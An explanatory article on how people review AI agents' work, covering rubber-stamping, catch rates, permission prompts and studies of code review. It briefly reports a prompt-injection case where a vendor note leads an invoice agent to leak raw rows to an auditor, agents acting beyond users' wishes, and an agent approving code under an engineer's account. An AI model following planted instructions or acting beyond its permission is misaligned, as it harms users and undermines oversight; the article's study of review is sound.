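# Human checking of AI agents' work: why it turns into rubber-stamping, what that costs, and how to review properly

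## What it means to check an agent's work

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal from a person, plans its own steps and carries them out with tools such as a browser, files or a code interpreter. Agents now fill in forms, analyse data, write code and draft reports. They also make mistakes, so organisations that use them usually want a person to look at the agent's next action before it happens, or at the result before anyone uses it. Human checking covers everything that person does, from setting limits before the agent starts to comparing the finished work with its source documents.

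Checks on an agent's work often fail because the reviewer rubber-stamps it, approving an output or action without examining it well enough to notice if it is wrong. The log records the same click for a rubber-stamped approval as for a careful one, so telling them apart takes some care.

### What an agent does that a chatbot does not

A company that buys from a few hundred suppliers has to reconcile their invoices every month. Somebody matches each invoice to a purchase order and a delivery note, checks the amount and the tax, looks for duplicates, and enters the result in the ledger so that payment can go out. If a bookkeeper pastes one of these invoices into a chatbot, it returns text, and nothing else changes until the bookkeeper acts on it. An agent with the goal "reconcile October's supplier invoices" opens the mailbox, downloads the attachments, queries the ordering system, writes to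 the ledger and emails a supplier about a missing order number.

*Trustworthy agents in practice*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an agent's work as a loop. The agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it has finished or needs a person's input. In the guide's example, an agent filing an expense claim submits a hotel receipt, and the system flags the charge for exceeding a nightly cap. The agent does not know the cap, so it may pause to ask whether it should fetch the company's expense policy, a step nobody wrote into its instructions.

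So the user hands over some judgement along with the labour. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study for the research institute Data & Society, calls this delegating discretion, and it calls the space between what a user asks for and what the agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap". The invoice job has many such gaps. The bookkeeper probably never said whether a price 2% above the purchase order still counts as a match, or whether two invoices with the same number and different dates are duplicates, so the agent decided during the run.

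Longer runs are also more likely to contain an error, and an early one, such as a misread currency in step 3, can spoil every later step that depends on it. If a run takes 40 steps and each has an independent 99% chance of being right, only about 67% of runs will finish without an error (0.99 to the power of 40). The real figure is probably higher, because agents notice and fix some of their own mistakes.

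The reviewer instead gets a trace, a readable record of the agent's steps, tool calls and stated reasons. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, distinguishes this trace from the outcome, which is the state of things when the run ends. A flight-booking agent may finish with the message that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. Likewise, a bookkeeper who reads "all invoices reconciled" in a trace still has to check the ledger.

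Traces are also long. In one case that Passi and Singh recount, five agents exchanged 90 messages while trying to work out which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart, and the log ran to 7,230 words. Some parts of a trace are weaker evidence than others, because a model's explanation of why it did something can be incomplete or wrong. A log entry showing that the agent opened a file is stronger evidence than the agent's statement that it read the file carefully.

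### Before, during and after the run

A person can check the invoice agent before it starts, while it works, or after it finishes. Passi and Singh call these steering, real-time monitoring and post-hoc auditing.

Before the run, the bookkeeper decides what the agent may do. In Anthropic's products, a user can set each kind of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so the agent might read the mailbox freely, need approval before emailing a supplier, and have no access to the bank account. In Anthropic's coding tool, the user can also read, edit and approve the agent's whole plan in advance. If an invoice agent worked this way, a bookkeeper might notice that the plan never compares invoices with delivery notes, which is much easier to fix before the run than after a thousand ledger entries. But a plan cannot cover situations nobody has met yet, such as a supplier changing bank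 details in the middle of the month.

During the run, users usually check an agent's work through permission prompts, which are requests to approve a single action before it runs. If the action can't be undone, this is the last chance to stop it. But it is hard to judge the work at that point, because the user has to work out what the agent has been doing from material that keeps changing.

Once the agent has finished, the bookkeeper can review the complete ledger, the trace and the source documents. But if the agent has already paid a supplier twice, the audit finds the double payment too late to prevent it. Passi and Singh observe that most research on human oversight of AI concentrates on checks made after the run, and they regard checking only the accuracy of the output as potentially the shallowest form of oversight for agents. Whether a check comes too late depends on the set-up. If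 the agent puts payments into a draft batch that goes to the bank on Friday, the bookkeeper can still do a full check on Thursday.

### Approving an action and verifying an output

A person answering a permission prompt decides only whether the agent may take a step. To verify the output, they have to decide whether it is right, and they need something to compare it with, here the purchase order and the delivery note. Someone who has approved many steps can easily believe they have also checked that the work is correct. A bookkeeper can approve forty prompts to read files and write ledger entries, all legitimate, and end up with a ledger that has the wrong tax rate throughout.

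Attacks on the agent widen the gap. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni et al., 2026) gives an example based on the same task. A user tells an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the summary totals. One vendor's note contains planted instructions (a prompt injection), and the agent follows them and copies the raw invoice rows into a file named report.csv. The user is then asked whether to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has already permitted the tool and approved the recipient, and the file name is ordinary. Saying yes is reasonable given what is on the screen, but it sends the auditor the raw data that the user meant to withhold.

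Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, one that a person can recognise only by relating the proposed action to earlier steps. They contrast it with a local violation, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient, which is visible in the request itself. Telling people to read the prompt more carefully helps them catch local violations but not cumulative ones, because the evidence for those is in the trace or inside the file and the prompt omits it.

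Checking an agent's output can miss a flawed method, as Passi and Singh found in a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents. The task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off, by averaging over each fly and then over the group. One agent's figures fell within the accepted tolerance, and the team at first counted the run as a success. They then went through the agent's steps and found that it had used a single fly to represent all the others, which happened to move at close to the average speed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong."

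Whether a result that is right by luck counts as an error depends on what the work is for. If an invoice total is right by luck, the supplier still gets the right amount this month, but the luck is a problem if the company plans to rely on the same procedure next month. A reviewer has to decide what counts as an error before counting any, because every figure below depends on that definition.

### Counting errors

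Suppose the agent reconciles 1,000 invoices. Each reconciled invoice is one output, and an output is wrong if its ledger entry disagrees with the documents. If 50 outputs are wrong, the error rate, which is the share of an agent's outputs that are wrong before anyone checks them, is 5%.

A reviewer then approves or rejects each of the 1,000. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer identifies as wrong. An escaped error is one that passes review and reaches whoever uses the output, in this case whoever pays the supplier. A false alarm is a correct output that a reviewer or an automatic checker marks as wrong. Somebody then has to look at it again while the supplier waits for the money. The table compares five imaginary reviewers. The two who catch 20% and 90% of the errors also wrongly reject 2% of the correct invoices, a figure assumed for the example.

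| Reviewer | Catch rate | Errors caught (of 50) | Escaped errors | False alarms (of 950) | Outputs approved (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0 | 50 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Catches 20% of errors | 20% | 10 | 40 | 19 | 971 |
| Catches 90% of errors | 90% | 45 | 5 | 19 | 936 |
| Makes no mistakes | 100% | 50 | 0 | 0 | 950 |
| Rejects 50 outputs at random (average result) | 5% | 2.5 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 950 |

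If 50 of 1,000 invoices are wrong, a reviewer who catches 20% of the errors misses 40. About 4.1% of the invoices this reviewer approves are still wrong, so checking all 1,000 lowers the error rate from 5% by less than one percentage point. A reviewer who catches 90% misses 5, and the error rate among approved invoices falls to about 0.5%.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

A careful reviewer and one who checks nothing can have the same approval rate, which is often the first thing managers look at when they suspect rubber-stamping. As the table shows, if 95% of outputs are right, a perfect reviewer approves 95% of them, but so does a reviewer who rejects 50 invoices (5%) without opening any.

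The algebra is short. Write $e$ for the error rate, $c$ for the catch rate and $f$ for the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects. The approved share is then

$$1 - ec - (1-e)f,$$

and with an error rate of 5% this is $1 - 0.05c - 0.95f$. Going from catching nothing to catching everything lowers the approval rate by only five points. Wrongly rejecting one correct invoice in twenty lowers it by almost as much. And the better the agent, the less the figure can reveal: at an error rate of 0.5%, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5% of what comes in.

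An approval rate can still show that a reviewer is missing errors if someone knows the error rate from another source. A reviewer can't catch more wrong outputs than they reject. A reviewer who approves 99% of these 1,000 invoices has rejected ten, so if 50 were wrong, they caught at most 20% of them, even if all ten rejections were deserved. But to know that 50 were wrong, somebody must have checked a batch thoroughly.

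Review differs from rubber-stamping in that the reviewer treats wrong outputs differently from right ones. A reviewer who rejects 5% of invoices at random turns down 5% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones, so the rejections carry no information. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, describe this using signal detection theory, a framework for how people pick out a signal from noise. A reviewer's sensitivity is how well they can detect errors, and their response bias is how readily they report an error on given evidence. A bookkeeper whose boss has just complained about a missed duplicate invoice may start rejecting more of everything. They will then catch more duplicates but also reject more correct invoices, without having become better at telling the two apart.

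This is also why the catch rate is not enough on its own. Someone who rejects all 1,000 invoices has a catch rate of 100%, but also raises 950 false alarms. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, encountered this problem while designing a test of how well people work with an AI assistant. A test that gives credit only for caught errors rewards people for being suspicious. Hossain and colleagues likewise report two approval rates. With a conventional permission prompt, participants in their experiment approved 91.7% of the legitimate requests and 55.0% of the unsafe ones, so they could tell the two apart only to some degree.

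The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, also distinguishes genuine review from rubber-stamping in automated decisions about people. In 2019 it wanted organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with an AI system and also could not show that they had genuinely assessed its outputs, according to a law firm's summary, Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). The ICO's later guidance on recruitment, *Meaningful human involvement*, describes a hiring manager who reads the applications that a tool has scored green but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as rubber-stamped, even though the manager considered other candidates properly.

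Invoice review can be uneven in the same way. A bookkeeper may study every invoice the agent marked "mismatch" but click through those it marked "matched", which is where a duplicate the agent missed would be. An average catch rate over all 1,000 invoices would hide this difference, so it helps to calculate the rate separately for each group.

A reviewer can also be busy without checking the work. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 regular users of generative AI, some of whom described prompting, approving and asking for fixes while attending only to whether the final result seemed to work. The paper calls it a lapse in effective oversight when a user stays involved but accepts outputs without sufficiently evaluating their substance. It also notes that someone who hardly touches the keyboard may be reading closely, so a log of clicks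 is poor evidence of whether a user checked the work.

### Automation bias and automation complacency

Research on automation supplies two terms for how a person's checking can go wrong, and people often run them together.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's suggestion instead of looking for and weighing other evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also applies the term to discounting information that contradicts the system. For example, a bookkeeper might see eight boxes on the delivery note where the agent entered ten, and still accept the agent's figure.

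Automation complacency is monitoring an automated system less closely because it is usually right. For example, a bookkeeper might stop opening the delivery notes after three months without finding an error.

The two are hard to separate in practice. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the experiments, concluded that they overlap and that attention plays the central part in both.

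## How people check agent work today

Researchers either ask people how they check agents' work or collect records of what they did. The studies below recorded whether people looked at the work at all, what they approved or stopped, and how much they edited or wrote in response. None measured what share of the agents' errors people caught.

Most records of how people check agents' work come from programming, where nearly every approval leaves a timestamp. There is less evidence about people like the bookkeeper with the invoices, and most of it is self-reported.

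### What development teams report

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed and surveyed people who build agents. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams whose agents served real users. Their online survey drew 306 replies, 86 of which described an agent in production or in a pilot. Every survey question was optional, and they received only 31 answers about how teams evaluate their agents.

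Of those 31 respondents, 74% rely on human verification, where domain experts, operators or end users decide whether the outputs are correct. Respondents could pick several methods, and 52% use an AI model as a judge to grade the output, 42% use fixed rules, and 39% combine a model judge with human verification. In the interviews, every team with a model judge also used human reviewers. The judge gives each response a confidence score, and experts review the low-scoring responses plus a random sample of the high-scoring ones.

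With only 31 responses, the true share of agent builders who rely on people could be anywhere from about 57% to 86%, even if the sample were random. The sample also wasn't random, since many respondents came through the researchers' own networks and events for agent developers.

People also tend to stay involved during the run. In the survey, 68% of agents execute at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% execute fewer than five. The interviewed teams deliberately keep runs short, partly because an agent's plan can differ from one run to the next. But a step limit only determines when the agent hands back control, and the person may press "continue" without reading the work carefully.

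Teams rely heavily on people mostly because they have little else to check with, according to Pan and colleagues. Of the 20 teams they interviewed, 15 evaluated their agent without a benchmark set, a fixed collection of tasks with known right answers. They used user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions instead. In regulated fields, no public data exists to build such a set from, and two teams spent months collecting and labelling their own. Another team's clients each have their own tools and procedures, so a test set for one client would be little use for another.

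Most tasks also give no quick signal of success. Code can be compiled and tested right away, but mistakes by an agent that prepares insurance approvals may go unnoticed for weeks, until a claim costs money or a patient's treatment is late. And work such as customer support or compliance takes judgement that a fixed rule can't capture. The survey covered which methods teams use but didn't measure how many errors the experts find, so none of this shows that human checkers are good at catching them.

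### What the logs of coding agents record

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on usage data from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code asks the user to approve each action by default, but users can switch to full auto-approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%.

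Interruptions also rose with experience, which suggests that people weren't simply giving up on checking. Users with around 10 sessions stopped the agent in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. A turn is the stretch of work between the user's message and the agent's next stop.

Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how people oversee the agent. New users approve each step in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The company concludes that experienced users aren't necessarily abandoning oversight, and it argues against rules that would require a person to approve every action. It has an interest in that conclusion because it sells the agent.

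The reading is plausible, but the data don't show whether the interruptions catch the errors. If an agent goes wrong in 20 of 100 turns and its user interrupts nine, those nine could all be bad turns, for a catch rate of 45%, or all good ones, for a catch rate of zero. The reasons for interrupting don't settle it either. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude itself sorted by reason, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had enough help to carry on alone. Anthropic adds that experienced users may bring harder tasks, which would need more input anyway.

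The company also looked at agents that its customers build on its models. People had some involvement in 87% of these agents' actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on the most complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because the classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides data from outside the vendors, drawn from almost 18,000 coding sessions whose logs open-source developers had agreed to publish. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted about as often as in Anthropic's data. They also corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after roughly 46% of prompts. Counting interruptions as well, users objected on half of all turns. The agent asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

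So these users were not passive, although early adopters who publish their logs may be more attentive than most. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the user then saved to the project, a way of working known as vibe coding. Users pushed back about as often in these sessions as in others, but the resulting code introduced 0.47 security flaws per 1,000 lines, according to an automatic scanner, compared with 0.12 where people wrote all the code. This may be because users complain about problems they can see, such as a button that does nothing, and miss flaws that don't show on the screen. Differences in the kinds of project could also explain some of the gap.

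Baumann and colleagues measured how much of the agent's code users kept. Vibe coders kept 65% of it, and people who wrote code alongside the agent kept 56%. This measure has the same problem as approval rates, because the vibe coders may have received better code or may have looked at it less.

Users look at only part of an agent's work, probably partly because each prompt produces so much of it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, found that one prompt leads to around ten actions and 2,400 words of output on average. Users made about 70% of the decisions on what to do, but only 20% of those on how to do it. Each prompt produced about 3,200 words in sessions where the user was an expert at the task, compared with 600 in novice sessions.

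Some products have almost eliminated permission prompts. Cursor's coding tool has a mode in which an automatic classifier judges the actions that other safeguards don't cover. The tool interrupts the user in only about 7% of chats in this mode. In the rest, users who want to check the agent have to watch it without being prompted or inspect the finished work.

### Reviews of agent-written code

Programmers usually propose a change as a pull request, a set of edits that colleagues can comment on before somebody merges it into the shared code. On GitHub, the largest site for pull requests, the discussion is often public, so researchers can see who reviewed each one.

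Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in fairly popular repositories. They found no recorded review for 61% of them. AI tools alone reviewed most of the rest, and only about 16% of all the pull requests had a human reviewer.

That looks less damning when compared with how the same projects treat code by people. The table below covers only repositories with pull requests from both agents and people. The rows on AI-only and human reviewers are calculated from the paper's counts.

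| | Pull requests by agents | Pull requests by people |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Reviewed by AI only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| At least one human reviewer | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Human comments that only instruct an AI agent | 25.9% | 1.6% |

People in these projects were about as likely to comment on an agent's code as on a colleague's, but the comments differed. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, like "fix the formatting". The rest included real criticism, but also "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me), so even those comments may not mean that someone checked the code carefully.

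Things may have improved since. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tracked merged pull requests in public projects over time. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written ones had been merged without any human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen towards 14%, about the same as for human-written code. But for 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who ran the agent. The comparable figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' code gets either more or less independent review than people's code, depending on whether that developer is counted as a reviewer or as an author checking their own work.

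*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by agents, and compares the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half. A reviewer on GitHub can approve, request changes or just comment. The share of approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of requests for changes halved from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines of code dropped by 22% between a reviewer's first tenth of reviews and the last. Over the same months, approvals of human-written code in the same projects went down, so reviewers hadn't just become more lenient in general.

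Approvals may have risen because the agents' code got better. Yu and colleagues have no measure of code quality and say they can't rule this out. They favour habituation because the reviewers whose approvals rose most were also the ones whose comments fell. But better code could easily have the same effect, since it leaves less to comment on. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) reports the same rise, but from the same collection of pull requests, so it adds little independent support.

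Agarwal and colleagues present their trend as the opposite of this one. Both can be true, because one measures whether a review took place and the other measures how much a repeat reviewer wrote. A project could start reviewing every pull request from an agent but review each one less thoroughly. Other evidence suggests that people put more effort into reviewing AI-generated code. *Who Pays the Review Cost? (2026)* cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

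All of these counts treat every approval as a person's. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) tested that assumption at a London fintech startup where Manji leads a team of three engineers. From 3 October 2026, the company merged 263 changes into its main code, excluding routine updates by bots. Every change had passed its tests and had an approval from an account other than its author's. But for 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from an AI agent using Manji's account. The agent was sometimes passing on Manji's decision and sometimes making its own, and nobody recorded which.

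The two other engineers answered questions about their own reviews. One said that review agents read the changes, run the tests and draft the comments, and the engineer then checks their findings and decides. This engineer usually reads "a good part of the diff" (the list of changed lines), "but not every line." Two respondents can only provide an illustration, but their answers mean that agents also did part of the work behind the approvals from human accounts.

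### What workers say about themselves

In Sonar's 2026 State of Code survey of more than 1,100 professional developers, 96% said they don't fully trust AI-generated code, and 48% said they always verify it before committing it (saving it to the project's history). Sonar sells software that checks code, so it benefits if companies worry that developers distrust AI-generated code but don't always verify it. It also reports that its customers are 44% less likely to suffer outages from AI-generated code, a finding that helps it sell its software.

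The two figures conflict less than they seem to. The 48% includes only developers who always verify AI code, so it leaves out someone who checks nine changes in ten, and few developers would say they fully trust a colleague's code either. It may be more informative that 38% find AI code more work to review than a colleague's.

The best recent figures for office work in general come from Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026). The research group and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,106 employed US adults in July 2026 about ten common tasks, such as analysing data and maintaining records. Workers used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with only minor edits, and heavily reworked or mostly redid 5%. These figures measure editing, so they don't distinguish workers who checked an output and found it correct from workers who never checked it.

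Resume Now, which sells an AI résumé builder, asked 1,012 employed US adults directly about checking. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Slop Survey* (2026), 35% said they rarely or only occasionally review AI output before using it. The company benefits from alarming headlines, so this figure should be treated with caution, but people also tend to overstate how careful they are, so the real share could be higher. Both worker surveys cover all kinds of AI output, including plain chatbot answers.

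We can't tell from any of these surveys what respondents mean by checking. A developer who "always verifies" might read every line or only start the program to see whether it opens.

### Habits that recur

Reading only the final answer is probably the most common shortcut. Some of the regular AI users Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed did this, which is understandable with ten actions behind every prompt. This catches a wrong total if the reader knows roughly what the total should be, but not a flawed method like the one in the fruit fly study.

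Many people also check only when something looks odd. Anthropic describes roughly this habit among its experienced users, and it saves a lot of time if wrong outputs look different from right ones. An invoice with a missing amount does look different, but one with last year's tax rate looks normal.

Others run the result once and take success as proof. An engineer at Manji's company found that a test in an agent's code had passed its official run but failed three of five runs on the engineer's own machine. A test that fails 60% of the time passes a single run 40% of the time, but passes five in a row only about 1% of the time. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, also point out that when the same AI writes both the code and its tests, a pass is no longer independent evidence, and the user has to check that the tests require the right behavior.

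Finally, people trust summaries. Wang and colleagues note that novice programmers may rely on an agent's explanation and on visible results, while experienced ones prefer to inspect the code. But a summary can also mislead an expert, even when no language model wrote it. On 1 October, before Manji's company began enforcing its rules on every merge, a script read a general status instead of the required test result and merged four changes. Three had failed the test, and the fourth had no test run before the merge. The company's change log listed all four as green.

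## How many errors reviewers catch in experiments

Measuring what share of errors reviewers catch requires knowing in advance which outputs are wrong. Companies seldom know this about an agent's everyday work, so the figures come from experiments. Researchers plant an error, or pick a task whose right answer they already know, and count how many people notice the error. People reviewing AI output missed at least a third of the errors in nearly every experiment below, and in the largest one they missed 86%.

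### Dangerous commands in permission prompts

The largest experiment is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who did coding work with the agent in a study environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so nothing dangerous could run. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the test was about.

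Of the 1,053 testers, 143 blocked the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic also gave the commands to the classifier behind auto mode, a setting in which an AI model decides whether each action may go ahead. The classifier blocked 937 of them (89%), and its rate stayed flat regardless of session length.

Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier blocked alone. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved.

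With so many testers, chance could shift the 13.6% by only about two points either way, but the setting could shift it much more. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and deleting a database in a vendor's test environment harms no one. Some testers may have guessed this and approved requests without reading them carefully. Developers whose own files are at risk would probably read more carefully, although they also answer prompts all day with nobody grading their answers. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, which used different requests and a different task, people refused 45% of the unsafe requests, more than three times the rate of Anthropic's testers.

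Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so we can't tell how well they distinguished harmless commands from dangerous ones. As a rough comparison, Anthropic's usage data shows that real users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. If the testers also refused 3% of harmless commands, they could tell the two apart, but only slightly.

Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve by reflex. The figure alone is weak evidence, since most commands are harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, which is stronger evidence because it shows that they do say no when they have something to consider. But people often reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so a rejected plan needn't contain a mistake.

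Many users have also chosen to see fewer prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do most things on a computer.

The company also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session for how bad the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant something like deleting rows from a live database. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode.

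This is closer to real work than the experiment, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different jobs. Someone about to work on a live database might well switch to manual approval, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. The percentages also depend on which incidents the safety systems flag. If they flag more trivial incidents in auto mode, the share of serious ones there would be lower even if users were no safer.

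Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify making it the default. It also chose which commands counted as clearly dangerous, and a classifier should do well on those. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, includes a harder test, in which the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions where Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of these misses, it identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. The post called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves each action by hand, and Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes.

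Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepts that people can't safely approve an action every few steps. He points out that the classifier still let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that auto mode stops prompt injection. The human testers' result seems safer to rely on than the classifier's, because they approved most of the dangerous commands regardless of how good the classifier is.

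### Finished answers from a web agent

A permission prompt shows one command, but reviewers of finished work usually have an answer and a trace, which should make errors easier to find. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies at Microsoft Research that tested this, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, works in a web browser and records its steps along with screenshots.

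In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once. One task was to find out how much a family with two small children would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets, if they went four times a year. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right figure. If one child pays the youth price, an estimate that is off by $5 makes the cost of four visits off by $20.

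Another task was to collect every tuna appetizer from a recipe site, and five of ten attempts went wrong. Usually the agent hadn't scrolled down to the appetizer section, although its heading was visible on the screen. Ordering a pizza failed only once in nine attempts. In that attempt, the log listed three items in the cart, the browser showed two, and the participant believed the log.

Some participants had doubts but didn't act on them. One saw that the agent wasn't on the aquarium's official website, remarked that this "kinda defeats the point", and trusted the answer anyway. Others knowingly accepted an incomplete result, such as five recipes out of six, because they considered it good enough. The failures in this study are joint failures of the person and the agent, so they don't show what share of the agent's errors people caught.

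Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave people finished agent runs and asked whether each answer was correct. People always had access to the full trace, with one of three summaries beside it that the researchers had made by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's steps in order. A citation summary explained the answer in a short text, with phrases that linked to screenshots. A specification listed what a correct answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed.

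| Summary shown | Wrong answers recognised | Correct answers accepted | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The percentages for wrong answers come from small counts of 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgements. Each summary also came with its own set of tasks, so the flowchart may have had the harder ones. These results are too weak to conclude that a specification nearly doubles the catch rate.

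When people accepted a wrong answer, the reason they gave most often was that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." Another believed the result because the steps "seem logical."

In the aquarium task, for example, the agent's plan was to look up the pass price and the ticket prices, multiply by four and subtract, as a careful person would. Anyone checking that plan will find nothing wrong, because the mistake is in one number that the agent made up while carrying it out. A flowchart shows the plan and leaves out the number. But people also disliked having no view of the process. Several found the specification disjointed, and they went back to the original trace twice as often with it as with the flowchart.

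In the last study, the researchers tested a display that linked a specification directly to the relevant steps and screenshots in the trace. Twelve new people each judged eight answers, half of which were wrong. They used the new display for four answers and the ordinary trace for the other four. They could use the web freely and had about five minutes per answer.

When people found an error, they took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, which is two more correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that people recognised 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with each display, so the gain in accuracy came entirely from fewer false alarms.

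People who missed an error were also more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6. There were only 11 misses with each display, so the true increase could be close to zero. A plausible reason for an increase is that the new display showed a green tick beside every requirement the agent's trace described as met, even if the agent was mistaken, so anyone relying on the ticks was trusting the agent's own account of its work.

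### Code with hidden bugs

Programmers have an advantage over the aquarium visitors because they can run the code and see what happens. Dissanayake and colleagues followed up their interviews with an experiment on 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each person used a coding agent for six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed the supplied checks in another two. In the remaining two, it passed the checks but had a hidden bug that broke a less obvious requirement. Participants had instructions explaining that the checks covered only basic functionality.

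People fixed the hidden bug in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In another four they recognised it but didn't manage to fix it, so the catch rate was 45%. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did at least one thing beyond running the supplied checks.

The problem was their choice of checks. In 23 cases they only reran the example they already had, asked the agent to check its own code, or did something equally general. In 40 cases they tested for a problem suggested by the task's requirements, and 35 of these tests produced evidence of the bug. In five cases, the person had the evidence on the screen but didn't see what it meant.

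One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing it with a charge and an equal refund reveals the bug immediately, because the total should be zero, but testing it with a cancelled charge doesn't. People fixed 75% of the bugs in this task. They fixed 8% in another task, about conflicts, although the pilot runs gave no sign that it would be so much harder.

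The fix rate rose with skill, from 17% for self-described beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones, although the beginner and advanced groups each had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. People spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they caught the bug (10.8 minutes compared with 5.8), but this doesn't prove that more time would have helped the others, since repairing a bug takes time too.

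Participants were about as confident when the bug survived as when they fixed it. In 34 of the 43 cases where it survived, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement 4 or 5 out of 5. Participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and the fix rate then rose from 28% to 51%. Dissanayake and colleagues attribute this to better-aimed checks, since the number of people who checked stayed the same. But one participant said the results "made me think there might be a trap in the questions", a warning that people at work don't usually get.

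The tasks were small, and the researchers had planted the bugs. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) used mistakes that AI models had actually made. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if some condition doesn't hold. Developers can ask a model to write assertions that describe what a program should do, then review those instead of the whole program. That is much less to read, but it only helps if people can tell correct assertions from incorrect ones.

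In the experiment, 86 Python programmers each judged ten assertions, half of them correct. They accepted 74% of the correct ones and recognised 49% of the incorrect ones. Guessing at random would score 50% on both, so the programmers had some ability to tell them apart, but they beat chance only on the correct ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 either way.

One of the functions returns the items that two lists share, each listed once. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the right result is a single 1. The wrong assertion required two 1s because it kept duplicates from the first list. It seems to match the description because it includes sorting and checks for items in both lists. Ten developers who thought aloud during a follow-up often compared assertions with the documentation piece by piece, which would miss this kind of mistake.

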